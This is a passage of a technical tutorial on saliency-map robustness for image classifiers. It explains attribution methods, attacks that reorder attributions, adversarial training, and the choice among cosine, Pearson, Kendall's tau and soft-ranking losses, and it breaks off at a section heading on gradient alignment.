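# Training neural networks for stable saliency maps with gradient-alignment and rank-correlation losses

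## Saliency maps, rankings and the attacks that reorder them

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an input influences a neural network's output. For an image classifier, the map has the same height and width as the image, and its bright pixels mark where a small change would most affect a class's score. People use these maps to check whether a prediction rests on sensible evidence. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which retina specialists who saw a model's predictions together with attribution maps did better than both unaided specialists and the model alone.

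A saliency map is a picture of an attribution, which is a list of scores, one for each input feature. A change to an image that is too small to see can produce a very different attribution without changing the predicted class. One response is to train the network to keep its attributions stable under such changes, which first requires choosing how to score the features and how to measure the difference between two sets of scores.

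### Scoring the features

The simplest score goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear model, where the score of class $c$ is $w_c^\top x + b_c$ and the size of each weight tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels:

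$$g(x) = \nabla_x f_c(x).$$

This is the input gradient, where $f_c$ is the logit, the score for class $c$ before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The gradients used in training are derivatives with respect to the weights, with the input held constant. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, keep the largest of the three channels at each pixel. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. Some later papers differentiate the class probability or its logarithm instead of the logit, so it is worth checking which was used before comparing their numbers.

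The input gradient has a known defect, for which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny example. ReLU is the most common non-linear unit in image networks; it outputs $\max(z, 0)$. Take the one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and move $x$ from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, so $x$ plainly matters, yet the function is flat beyond $x = 1$ and the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), averages the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ (for images usually a black picture) to the input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

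$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, exactly the rise in the output. IG scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that IG is the only method of its kind that meets certain axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four replacement sets of axioms. In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues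 give a range of 20 to 300 calls to the network, so IG takes that many times as much compute as a plain gradient.

### Comparing two orders

Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank pixels by their influence on the class score, and most users read a saliency map as a ranking. The absolute size of a score means little, since doubling every logit doubles every input gradient without changing the predicted class or the order of the pixels. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue that because human attention is limited, an explanation usually comes down to a few top features, and that ordinary distances between attributions are a poor guide to whether those features have changed. In one of their image examples, a perturbed map that shared only 36% of its top 50 pixels with the original was closer to it by such a distance than a map that shared 92%.

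A four-input network shows how an order can flip. Let

$$f(x) = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_2).$$

At the input $(0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50)$ the ReLU unit is off, the output is 5.03 and the input gradient is $a = (4, 3, 2, 1)$. Swapping the second and third values changes each by 0.01 and leaves the output at 5.03. But the swap switches the unit on, and the gradient becomes $b = (4, 2, 3, 1)$, so feature 3 now outranks feature 2.

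Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, counts pairs. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, write it for two vectors of length $d$ as

$$\tau(a,b) = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(a_i - a_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(b_i - b_j).$$

Four features make six pairs. Five of them stand in the same order in $a$ and $b$ and one stands in the opposite order, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give $-1$. (Some papers, that of Singh and colleagues among them, print $\tau$ multiplied by 100.)

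Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that the two vectors have in common. With $k = 2$, the top features of $a$ are 1 and 2 and those of $b$ are 1 and 3, so the intersection is 50%.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a\rVert \lVert b\rVert)$. The elementwise products sum to $16 + 6 + 6 + 1 = 29$ and both vectors have length $\sqrt{30}$, so the cosine is $29/30 \approx 0.97$.

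So the same swap looks serious or trivial depending on the measure. Cosine similarity has the practical advantage of changing smoothly as the scores change. Tau and top-$k$ intersection stay constant until two features trade places and then jump, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use them. Training losses therefore use a substitute, and Wang and Kong prove, under some assumptions, that a higher cosine similarity goes with a higher expected $\tau$.

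The two rank measures do not always agree either. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) attacked ordinarily trained networks on several datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average top-100 intersection was 47% and $\tau$ only 0.18. On a set of flower photographs, the top-1000 intersection was 8% and $\tau$ was 0.50. Image size and $k$ both differ between the datasets, so neither figure is easy to compare across them. The paper also moved the field from Spearman's correlation, which correlates the rank positions themselves, to Kendall's. On two of its datasets, Spearman's measure was often too high to match how the maps looked.

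### The attribution attack

An attribution attack is an optimisation problem with two constraints. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(A(x),\, A(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,\;\; \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) = \arg\max_c f_c(x),$$

where $A$ is the attribution method and $D$ measures how far two attributions differ. The first constraint keeps $x + \delta$ inside an $\epsilon$-ball around the image, here in the sense that no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. The second keeps the predicted class. This form comes from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, a preprint that appeared at a conference in 2019. Others vary the constraints. Chen, Guo and colleagues, for instance, limit the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead.

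Their algorithm, the Iterative Feature Importance Attack or IFIA, runs as follows.

1. Choose a version of $D$ that has a derivative. In the top-$k$ attack, $D$ is minus the sum of the scores of the $k$ features that ranked highest in the original image, so raising $D$ drains importance from them. The mass-centre attack uses the distance by which the map's centre of mass has moved. A targeted attack adds up the scores inside a region that the attacker has picked.
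2. Starting from the original image, compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels and move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of that gradient's sign.
3. Clip the result so that no pixel is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, and go back to step 2, for $P$ rounds in all.
4. Among the $P$ images along the way, discard those whose predicted class has changed and return the one with the largest $D$.

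The attack applies the prediction constraint only in the last step, as a filter. No version of $D$ is $\tau$ itself, and $\tau$ could not guide the steps.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attack for 300 rounds with $\alpha = 0.5$ on 512 ImageNet images that a pre-trained SqueezeNet classified correctly. They attacked plain gradients, IG and a third method, DeepLIFT. When they randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks did far more damage than this random noise. Their effects on the rank measures were about the same, but the mass-centre attack changed the maps most visibly. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack. A targeted attack moved the focus of one map from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, while the network still classified the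 picture as a trailer truck.

Two years later Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made explanations reproduce arbitrary target maps. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog until its explanation matched that of a cat. They required the whole output vector, not just the label, to stay nearly the same, and its median change was on the order of 0.001.

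The gradient at a perturbed image is the correct gradient for that image, and it differs from the original because the network behaves differently there. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore rightly reject the conclusion that the attribution methods are broken. To first order, the gradient changes by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score with respect to the input. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-unit model, $S = \varphi(w^\top x)$. A perturbation $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes each saliency score by a relative amount proportional to $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, which grows with the number of inputs. This agrees with their finding that small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs. However, the model can't explain reordering, because its gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so all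 saliency scores grow or shrink by the same factor. Reordering requires parts of the network with different weight vectors that respond differently to the same small step, as in the four-input example above.

If the instability comes from the network, one can either smooth the explanation afterwards, as Dombrowski and colleagues did, or change the network. Much work has taken the second approach, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) summarizes it. With either approach, Chen, Wu and colleagues' caution applies that an attribution must be stable to be trusted, but stability doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

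### Min-max training

The most direct way to make a network withstand an attack is to run the attack during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this into one formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $L$ for a loss. The inner part finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that perturbation.

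No formula solves the inner part for a deep network, so the usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The search typically begins at a random point in the ball. Each round takes a step uphill on the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then moves any point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. When the ball limits each pixel separately, projecting means clipping each pixel. IFIA runs the same loop but maximizes the change in the attribution instead of the loss. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, though they conceded that some isolated higher maximum could exist. They tested only the classification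 loss, so the search may not behave as well when the objective is a distance between attributions.

Adversarial training is the special case in which $L$ is the classification loss. At every update, PGD perturbs the training images to make the network misclassify them, and the network then learns from the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried, but needed considerably larger networks than ordinary classification does. Training is slow because every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass, so an update with ten steps per image takes roughly eleven times as much computation as a normal one. Later versions such as TRADES and MART change the loss but keep the inner search for perturbations. All of these methods aim to keep the predicted label correct, and any stability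 they give the saliency map is a by-product.

Chen, Wu and colleagues instead include the attribution in the inner maximization of training. In each round, an attack step finds a nearby image that produces a large change in IG, and a gradient step updates the weights to reduce that change. They report that the method became very unstable as networks got deeper, and suspect that second derivatives were the cause.

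### The missing second derivative

An attribution already contains a first derivative, so adjusting it by gradient steps requires a second. An attacker needs the Hessian $H$, which describes how $g(x) = \nabla_x f_c(x)$ changes with the input $x$. To train the network, we instead need to know how $g$ changes with the weights, which is a mixed derivative of $f_c$ with respect to the input and the weights. Both take a lot of computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, estimate that regularising the input Hessian explicitly often makes training about four times slower.

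The Hessian is also useless in ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region the input gradient is constant and $H$ is zero. On the borders between regions the gradient jumps and $H$ does not exist. In the four-input network the gradient is $(4, 3, 2, 1)$ wherever $x_2 > x_3$ and $(4, 2, 3, 1)$ wherever $x_3 > x_2$. An attacker who computes the slope of $D$ at the original input gets zero for every pixel, so IFIA never leaves its starting point, although a step of 0.01 would reorder the features. The trainer is slightly better off, because within a region the gradient is a combination of products of weights and its derivative with respect to those weights does not vanish altogether. But that derivative contains no information about the location of the borders, where the order changes.

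The usual remedy is to replace ReLU, for this computation, with a smooth curve called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

Softplus is almost identical to ReLU for large $\beta$ and bends gently for small $\beta$. Its second derivative exists everywhere and is never zero. With $\beta = 10$ in the four-input network, the gradient at the original input is about $(4, 2.53, 2.47, 1)$ and the second derivative of the smoothed unit is about 2.5, so the attacker can now use gradient ascent. The swap of 0.01 changes the gradient to about $(4, 2.47, 2.53, 1)$. Smoothing makes the change in the scores about twenty times smaller, but the second and third inputs still trade ranks because their scores were nearly tied.

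For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the normalised gradient map can change between two nearby inputs with the same output. The bound is proportional to $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a stronger guarantee of stability, but it also makes the softplus network a worse approximation of the ReLU network used in practice. Dombrowski's and Ghorbani's groups therefore search for the perturbation on a softplus copy and then test the perturbed image on the original ReLU network, where their attacks still work.

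## Choosing a similarity measure: does cosine stand in for rank correlation?

Besides a smooth network, training needs a differentiable substitute for Kendall's $\tau$. Most losses use an $\ell_p$ distance, cosine similarity or Pearson correlation. The $\ell_1$ distance sums the absolute differences between the scores, and $\ell_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean.

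Let $a = (10, 3, 2, 1)$ be the original attribution and compare four others with it.

| Second attribution | $\ell_2$ distance | Cosine | Pearson | $\tau$ | Top-2 intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 2, 3) | 2.83 | 0.965 | 0.920 | 0 | 50% |
| (4, 3.5, 3, 2.5) | 6.28 | 0.838 | 0.885 | 1 | 100% |
| (20, 6, 4, 2) | 10.68 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| (20, 13, 12, 11) | 20 | 0.889 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

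The first vector keeps the top feature and reverses the other three, so half of the pairs agree, half disagree, and $\tau$ is 0. The second vector keeps the whole order and only narrows the gaps. Yet all three substitutes score the first vector as closer to $a$. Chen, Guo and colleagues pointed out this failure for distance.

The third vector doubles every score, which makes no difference to the map, and only the distance changes. The fourth adds 10 to every score, which lowers the cosine to 0.889 but doesn't change the order or the Pearson correlation.

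### Distance and the size of the gradient

In *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022) object to distance because it depends on scale. Software that draws a saliency map first rescales the scores to a fixed range of brightness, so the viewer sees only their relative sizes. Joo and colleagues call a criterion normalization invariant if it gives the same value to any two networks whose input gradients are identical everywhere once divided by their lengths. Their Lemma 3 states that the $\ell_2$ distance between the gradients at $x$ and $x + \delta$ is not normalization invariant.

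The proof takes one line. Multiplying the last layer of a network by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every input gradient by $\alpha$ and leaves the predicted class alone. The distance becomes

$$\lVert \alpha\nabla f(x+\delta) - \alpha\nabla f(x)\rVert_2 = \alpha\,\lVert \nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\rVert_2,$$

which training can make as small as it likes by shrinking $\alpha$.

Suppose the gradient is $(3, 4)$ at an image and $(4, 3)$ at its perturbed copy. The Euclidean distance between them is 1.41, the cosine is 0.96, and Kendall's $\tau$ is $-1$ because the two features swap ranks. Multiplying both gradients by 0.1 reduces the distance to 0.14 but leaves the cosine and $\tau$ unchanged, and the order of the features is still reversed.

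In a real training run, shrinking the logits raises the classification loss, since the network then gives the correct class a lower probability. But if the distance term has enough weight, some shrinking still lowers the total loss. Joo and colleagues found a similar effect in two-layer networks trained on a synthetic two-class problem. When they added a regularizer that favours less confident predictions, the distance between the gradients at two neighbouring points fell. This was mainly because the gradients had become shorter, and the cosine between them was very low.

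Cosine similarity passes the invariance test because it divides by the lengths of both gradients, but this also means it places no limit on those lengths. Joo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the gradient keeps its direction throughout a small ball around the image while its length falls towards zero at the edge, so its direction could flip just outside the ball. They therefore train with both a cosine term and an $\ell_2$ term.

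### The cosine–tau theorem

Scale invariance is a reason to prefer cosine to distance, but it does not imply that a higher cosine brings a higher $\tau$. Wang and Kong offer a theorem for this link and use it to justify IGR, a loss that raises the cosine similarity between the IG of a clean input and the IG of a perturbed one.

Their Theorem 1 compares two vectors $x$ and $x'$ by their similarity to a third, random vector $Y$. One can think of $Y$ as the attribution at the clean input and of $x$ and $x'$ as two candidate attributions at the perturbed input. The theorem has three assumptions.

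1. All entries of $x$, $x'$ and $Y$ are non-negative.
2. A chain of small changes leads from $x$ to $x'$. Each link either swaps two entries or scales one entry down, and the cosine similarity with $Y$ must not rise along the way. (Without that last condition the chain would be no restriction, since shrinking entries one at a time connects any two positive vectors, up to their overall length.)
3. The conclusion concerns an expectation over $Y$, and not each single $Y$.

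Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}_Y[\tau(x, Y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Y[\tau(x', Y)].$$

The proof treats the two kinds of link separately.

**Swapping two entries.** Let features $p$ and $q$ satisfy $x_p > x_q$ and $y_p > y_q$, and let $x'$ be $x$ with these two entries exchanged. The lengths do not change, and the dot product with $Y$ falls by $(x_p - x_q)(y_p - y_q)$, so the cosine falls. The pair $(p, q)$ itself goes from agreement to disagreement, which lowers $\tau$. The swap also affects the pairs that $p$ and $q$ form with any third feature $r$. Their contribution to the sum in $\tau$ falls by

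$$\big[\mathrm{sign}(x_p - x_r) - \mathrm{sign}(x_q - x_r)\big]\,\big[\mathrm{sign}(y_p - y_r) - \mathrm{sign}(y_q - y_r)\big].$$

Neither bracket can be negative, because $p$ outranks $q$ in both vectors. So any swap that lowers the cosine also lowers $\tau$. This step holds for every $Y$ without averaging.

Suppose we shrink $x_1$ and leave the other scores unchanged. If $x_1$ passes no other score, the order stays the same and so does $\tau$. If it drops below $x_2$, then $\tau$ falls when $y_1 > y_2$ and rises when $y_1 < y_2$. Because either can happen, the theorem is stated in terms of the expected $\tau$. For the expected $\tau$ to fall along with the cosine, $y_1$ must be at least as large as $y_2$ with probability one half or more.

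The step involving that probability relies on an unstated assumption, that $Y$ is exchangeable. This means that shuffling its entries leaves its distribution unchanged, so no feature tends to score higher than another. Every possible $Y$ then has an equally likely mirror image with $y_1$ and $y_2$ swapped. Shrinking $x_1$ lowers the cosine when $y_1$ is large enough compared with a weighted sum of the other entries, including $y_2$. If a $Y$ with $y_1 < y_2$ meets this condition, so does its mirror image, because its first entry is larger and its second is smaller. So among the vectors for which the cosine falls, at least half have $y_1 \ge y_2$, as the step requires.

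Wang and Kong do not specify a distribution for $Y$ in their theorem. They refer to an exponential distribution in the proof, and independent draws from a single exponential distribution are exchangeable.

### A shorter argument

The mirror argument is strong enough to make the chain unnecessary. Let $u$ and $u'$ be $x$ and $x'$ divided by their lengths. Then $x$ has at least as high a cosine with $Y$ as $x'$ does exactly when

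$$\sum_i (u_i - u'_i)\, y_i \ge 0.$$

If $x$ ranks feature $i$ above feature $j$ and $x'$ ranks them the other way, then $u_i - u'_i$ is greater than $u_j - u'_j$, so whenever $y_i < y_j$, swapping $y_i$ and $y_j$ makes the sum larger. The swapped vector therefore satisfies the inequality too, and among the vectors $Y$ that satisfy it, $y_i \ge y_j$ holds at least half the time. The same is true of every reversed pair, and pairs that $x$ and $x'$ order alike contribute equally to both values of $\tau$. So over the vectors $Y$ for which $x$ has the higher cosine, the expected $\tau$ of $x$ is at least as high as that of $x'$. This version requires neither a chain nor non-negative entries.

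The same argument works for Pearson correlation and $\ell_2$ distance. For Pearson correlation, we subtract the means before dividing by the lengths. For $\ell_2$ distance, we use $x_i - x'_i$ in place of $u_i - u'_i$ and a different constant on the right of the inequality. The reversed pairs behave the same way in both cases. Over exchangeable vectors, closeness by any of the three measures therefore goes with a higher $\tau$ on average, which gives no reason to pick cosine over the other two. The case against distance rests on Lemma 3, where training shrinks both attributions at once. The theorem doesn't cover that situation, because it compares two candidates against a $Y$ whose distribution stays fixed.

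### Pixels are not exchangeable

Without exchangeability, the conclusion can fail. Let $x = (4.5, 4, 3.5)$ and shrink its first entry to get $x' = (3.9, 4, 3.5)$. Let $Y$ be either $(4, 5, 1)$ or $(5, 4, 1)$.

With $Y = (4, 5, 1)$, the cosine falls from 0.920 to 0.915, but $\tau$ rises from 1/3 to 1. With $Y = (5, 4, 1)$, the cosine falls from 0.931 to 0.913 and $\tau$ falls from 1 to 1/3. If the two values of $Y$ are equally likely, the expected $\tau$ is 2/3 before and after, and the theorem holds with equality. But if feature 2 usually scores higher than feature 1, so that $(4, 5, 1)$ occurs 80% of the time, the expected $\tau$ rises from 0.47 to 0.87 although the cosine falls in both cases.

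Image pixels resemble the lopsided version. An MNIST digit sits in the middle of a black square, so with a black baseline, a black corner pixel has an IG score of exactly zero for any network and almost never outranks a pixel in the centre. Photographs are less extreme, but their subjects also tend to be near the middle, where scores tend to be larger. Strictly speaking, then, the assumption is false for the data used to train networks with these losses.

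This problem may be limited. The argument needs the probability to be at least one half only for pairs that swap order, and two neighbouring pixels are nearly exchangeable because their distributions are similar. The problem remains for pairs that differ systematically, such as a background pixel and an object pixel, and a viewer would notice those reorderings first.

Wang and Kong support the theorem with two numerical checks. In a simulation with vectors of 10,000 entries, $\tau$ rose with the cosine. They also looked for the chains that the theorem requires and found them in at least 80% of cases for vectors of up to ten dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has far more dimensions, 3,072, but if the entries are exchangeable, the result holds even when a chain is missing, as the shorter argument shows.

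The simulation tells us more about why cosine and $\tau$ usually move together. Suppose that each feature's two scores come from a bivariate normal distribution with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, independently of the other features. With thousands of features the cosine then settles close to $\rho$, and $\tau$ settles close to

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho,$$

typically to within about 0.01 at 10,000 features. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.33, a cosine of 0.9 to 0.71 and a cosine of 0.99 to 0.91. In this idealised setting the relation is almost exact, and a loss that raises the cosine does raise $\tau$. It also has a long way to go, because a respectable-looking cosine of 0.9 still leaves about one pair in seven in the wrong order.

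Real attributions have heavier tails than a normal distribution and depend on position, so the formula is only a rough guide. It does explain how cosine and $\tau$ can disagree in the first two rows of the table but track each other in the simulation. With four features, one can choose scores that make the two measures disagree, but thousands of independent random features almost never produce such a pattern.

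### The largest scores dominate

Both failures in the table occur because the first entry of $a = (10, 3, 2, 1)$ accounts for 100 of the 114 units of the vector's squared length. If feature 1 keeps its score of 10 and the other three scores are reordered, feature 1 contributes 0.877 to the cosine and the other three together contribute between 0.088 and 0.123. The cosine therefore stays between 0.965 and 1, while $\tau$ ranges from 0 to 1.

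For a swap there is an exact formula. Exchanging entries $i$ and $j$ of an attribution $a$ gives a copy whose cosine with the original is

$$1 - \frac{(a_i - a_j)^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Swapping two neighbours in the ranking always lowers $\tau$ by the same amount, $4/(d(d-1))$, whatever their position. The cosine barely changes if the two scores are close but drops sharply if they are far apart. Exchanging the top two scores of $a$ lowers the cosine to 0.57, while exchanging the bottom two lowers it only to 0.99. Either swap lowers $\tau$ to 0.67.

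Whether this is a defect depends on what people do with the map. Someone who looks at the brightest region wants a measure that weights it heavily, and $\tau$ doesn't. In a map of 10,000 pixels where the top 1,000 matter, about 81% of all pairs lie entirely among the other 9,000. Shuffling those 9,000 at random while leaving the top 1,000 unchanged lowers $\tau$ to about 0.19, although the top-1,000 intersection is still 100%. For that use, cosine is closer than $\tau$ to what a viewer sees.

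Cosine similarity can miss changes in the middle of the ranking. When a few pixels have very large scores, the cosine can stay near 1 even as other pixels in the top 1,000 trade places with the background. A cosine-based training loss then does little to restore their order. A rise in cosine similarity is therefore good evidence that the largest scores have kept their relative sizes but weaker evidence about the ranking below them, so $\tau$ and top-$k$ intersection need to be measured separately.

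Many papers rank features by the magnitude of their scores, as Simonyan and colleagues did, but the gradient has positive and negative entries. A loss on signed vectors can therefore disagree with a score on magnitudes simply because one keeps the signs and the other drops them. For example, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows two attributions with a Pearson correlation of $-0.83$ whose magnitudes rank the features identically. Wang and Kong's assumption of non-negative entries avoids this problem, but a trainer who relies on that assumption should take absolute values before computing the cosine.

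### Cosine against Pearson

Pearson correlation came into this field before cosine had a theorem. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, a general min-max framework for training stable attributions, wanted to improve $\tau$ and top-$k$ intersection, could not differentiate either, and chose Pearson as "a good proxy". They gave no proof. Their loss rescales the correlation $r$ to

$$1 - \frac{r + 1}{2},$$

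which is 0 for perfectly correlated attributions and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

One good argument for their choice, which they did not make, is that non-negative vectors all lie in the same orthant, so even unrelated ones have a fairly high cosine. Two long vectors of independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. With exponentially distributed entries, it is about 0.5. In both cases $\tau$ is about 0, and so is the Pearson correlation, because subtracting the means removes the positive component the vectors share. A cosine of 0.75 between two maps of absolute scores could therefore mean moderate agreement or none. Like $\tau$, Pearson also stays the same when a constant is added to every score, as the last row of the table shows.

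Wang and Kong object that Pearson correlation becomes unstable when an attribution has low variance. For example, changing $(1.01, 1, 1, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1, 1, 1.01)$ moves two scores by only 0.02 each, but the Pearson correlation with the original falls from 1 to $-1$, while the cosine similarity falls only to 0.9999. Pearson subtracts the mean of 1, which leaves only deviations of 0.01 with opposite signs in the two vectors.

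But $\tau$ does almost the same. Of the six pairs, five have reversed and one is tied, which makes $-5/6$. If the purpose of the substitute is to predict $\tau$, Pearson does the better job here. The real difficulty lies in its derivative. For a centred vector $\tilde b$, with $\tilde a$ the other centred vector,

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial b} = \frac{1}{\lVert \tilde b\rVert}\left(\frac{\tilde a}{\lVert \tilde a\rVert} - r\,\frac{\tilde b}{\lVert \tilde b\rVert}\right),$$

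and the derivative of the cosine has the same form with the uncentred vectors. In the example $\lVert \tilde b\rVert$ is about 0.014 and $\lVert b\rVert$ is 2, so the factor in front is about 140 times larger for Pearson. A few nearly flat attributions in a batch could then swamp the update from all the others, and an attack that climbs the same loss would jump about.

This instability arises only when a map's scores are all about equal, and such a map has no meaningful ranking to preserve. If the entries are signed and roughly balanced around zero, their mean is close to zero and the two measures nearly coincide. If they are non-negative with many small scores and a few large ones, as in a typical map of absolute gradients, the spread is about as large as the mean. For exponentially distributed entries, centring shortens the vector by a factor of only 1.4. Cosine is also unstable when the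 gradient itself is close to zero, because its derivative grows as $1/\lVert b\rVert$.

The case against Pearson is valid but narrow. Cosine is the safer training loss when scores are non-negative and some maps may be flat, but adding a small constant to Pearson's denominator would fix most of its problems. Pearson's results are also easier to interpret because its zero point is clearer.

### Training on a softened ranking

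The remaining option is to smooth the ranking itself instead of replacing it. The trick is old. *Better Text Understanding Through Image-To-Text Transfer* (2017) swaps the sign function in $\tau$ for a hyperbolic tangent, on the grounds that Pearson correlation takes only linear dependence into account. *DiffKendall* (2023), a method for learning image classes from a few examples, uses

$$\tilde\tau_\alpha(a,b) = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tanh\big(\alpha(a_i-a_j)\big)\tanh\big(\alpha(b_i-b_j)\big)$$

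to compare the channels of a network's internal features, and includes a proof that $\tilde\tau_\alpha$ tends to $\tau$ as $\alpha$ grows.

A larger $\alpha$ brings the formula closer to the true $\tau$ but shrinks the slope available for training. For $(10, 3, 2, 1)$ and $(10, 1, 2, 3)$, whose true $\tau$ is 0, the formula gives 0.15 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.00 at $\alpha = 5$. For two scores that differ by 1, however, the derivative of the hyperbolic tangent is 0.42 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.0009 at $\alpha = 5$, so at the larger value training can hardly move them. With a very small $\alpha$, the hyperbolic tangent is almost a straight line, and the sum becomes the covariance of the two vectors times a constant, which no longer measures rank agreement. The useful settings lie between this covariance, which resembles Pearson's numerator, and the true $\tau$. Since $\alpha$ multiplies raw differences,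 doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$, so a trainer would have to normalize the attributions first or face Joo and colleagues' scaling problem again.

The second obstacle is the number of pairs to compare. *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&amp;Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss* (2024) applies the same smoothing to the logits of a large network and a small one that learns to imitate it. With 100 classes, there are 4,950 pairs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 scores and 4.7 million pairs, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion pairs. A loss for saliency maps would have to sample the pairs or restrict them. Ranking thickness, which Chen, Guo and colleagues maximize, restricts them by comparing only the top-$k$ features with the rest. It also uses the gap between two scores instead of a yes-or-no test of which is higher.

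Soft ranking avoids listing the pairs. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) gives each entry a fractional rank that varies smoothly with the scores, then minimizes the squared difference between those ranks and the correct ones. This amounts to maximizing a differentiable version of Spearman's correlation. Across 21 label-ranking datasets, adding the soft ranks improved results on 15, made little difference on 4 and worsened them on 2.

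Schwarzschild and colleagues applied this tool to attributions. They wanted different attribution methods to agree on the same input, and their experiments include no attacker. The loss combines the usual classification term with a weighted mix of two correlations between the plain gradient and IG: Pearson on the raw scores and soft Spearman on the ranks of their magnitudes. The printed formula adds the correlations to the loss, but an implementation has to subtract them to reward agreement. The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on three tabular datasets with six or seven input features each.

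On a housing dataset, training with the loss raised the share of feature pairs that the gradient and integrated gradients (IG) put in the same order from 87% to 96% on unseen data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, two methods not used in the loss, also rose from 56% to 79%. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple model around the input. On an electricity dataset, agreement improved while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

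In their coarse search, a mix of 75% soft Spearman and 25% Pearson worked best, and either correlation alone could give a worse balance of agreement and accuracy. The best proportion varied with the dataset and the measure of agreement. So a softened ranking can add something that a correlation of raw scores misses, at least with seven features. No loss built on soft ranks appears to exist yet for image-sized saliency maps under attack.

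## Aligning the gradient with the image

Attributional Robustness Training (ART), the method of Singh and colleagues, compares the input gradient with the image itself, rather than comparing the attribution at an image with the attribution at a perturbed copy. The idea goes back to the observation that the input gradients of ordinarily trained networks look like noise, while in networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks the object is often recognisable in the gradient. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, traced this to the geometry of classification.

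### Alignment and the decision boundary

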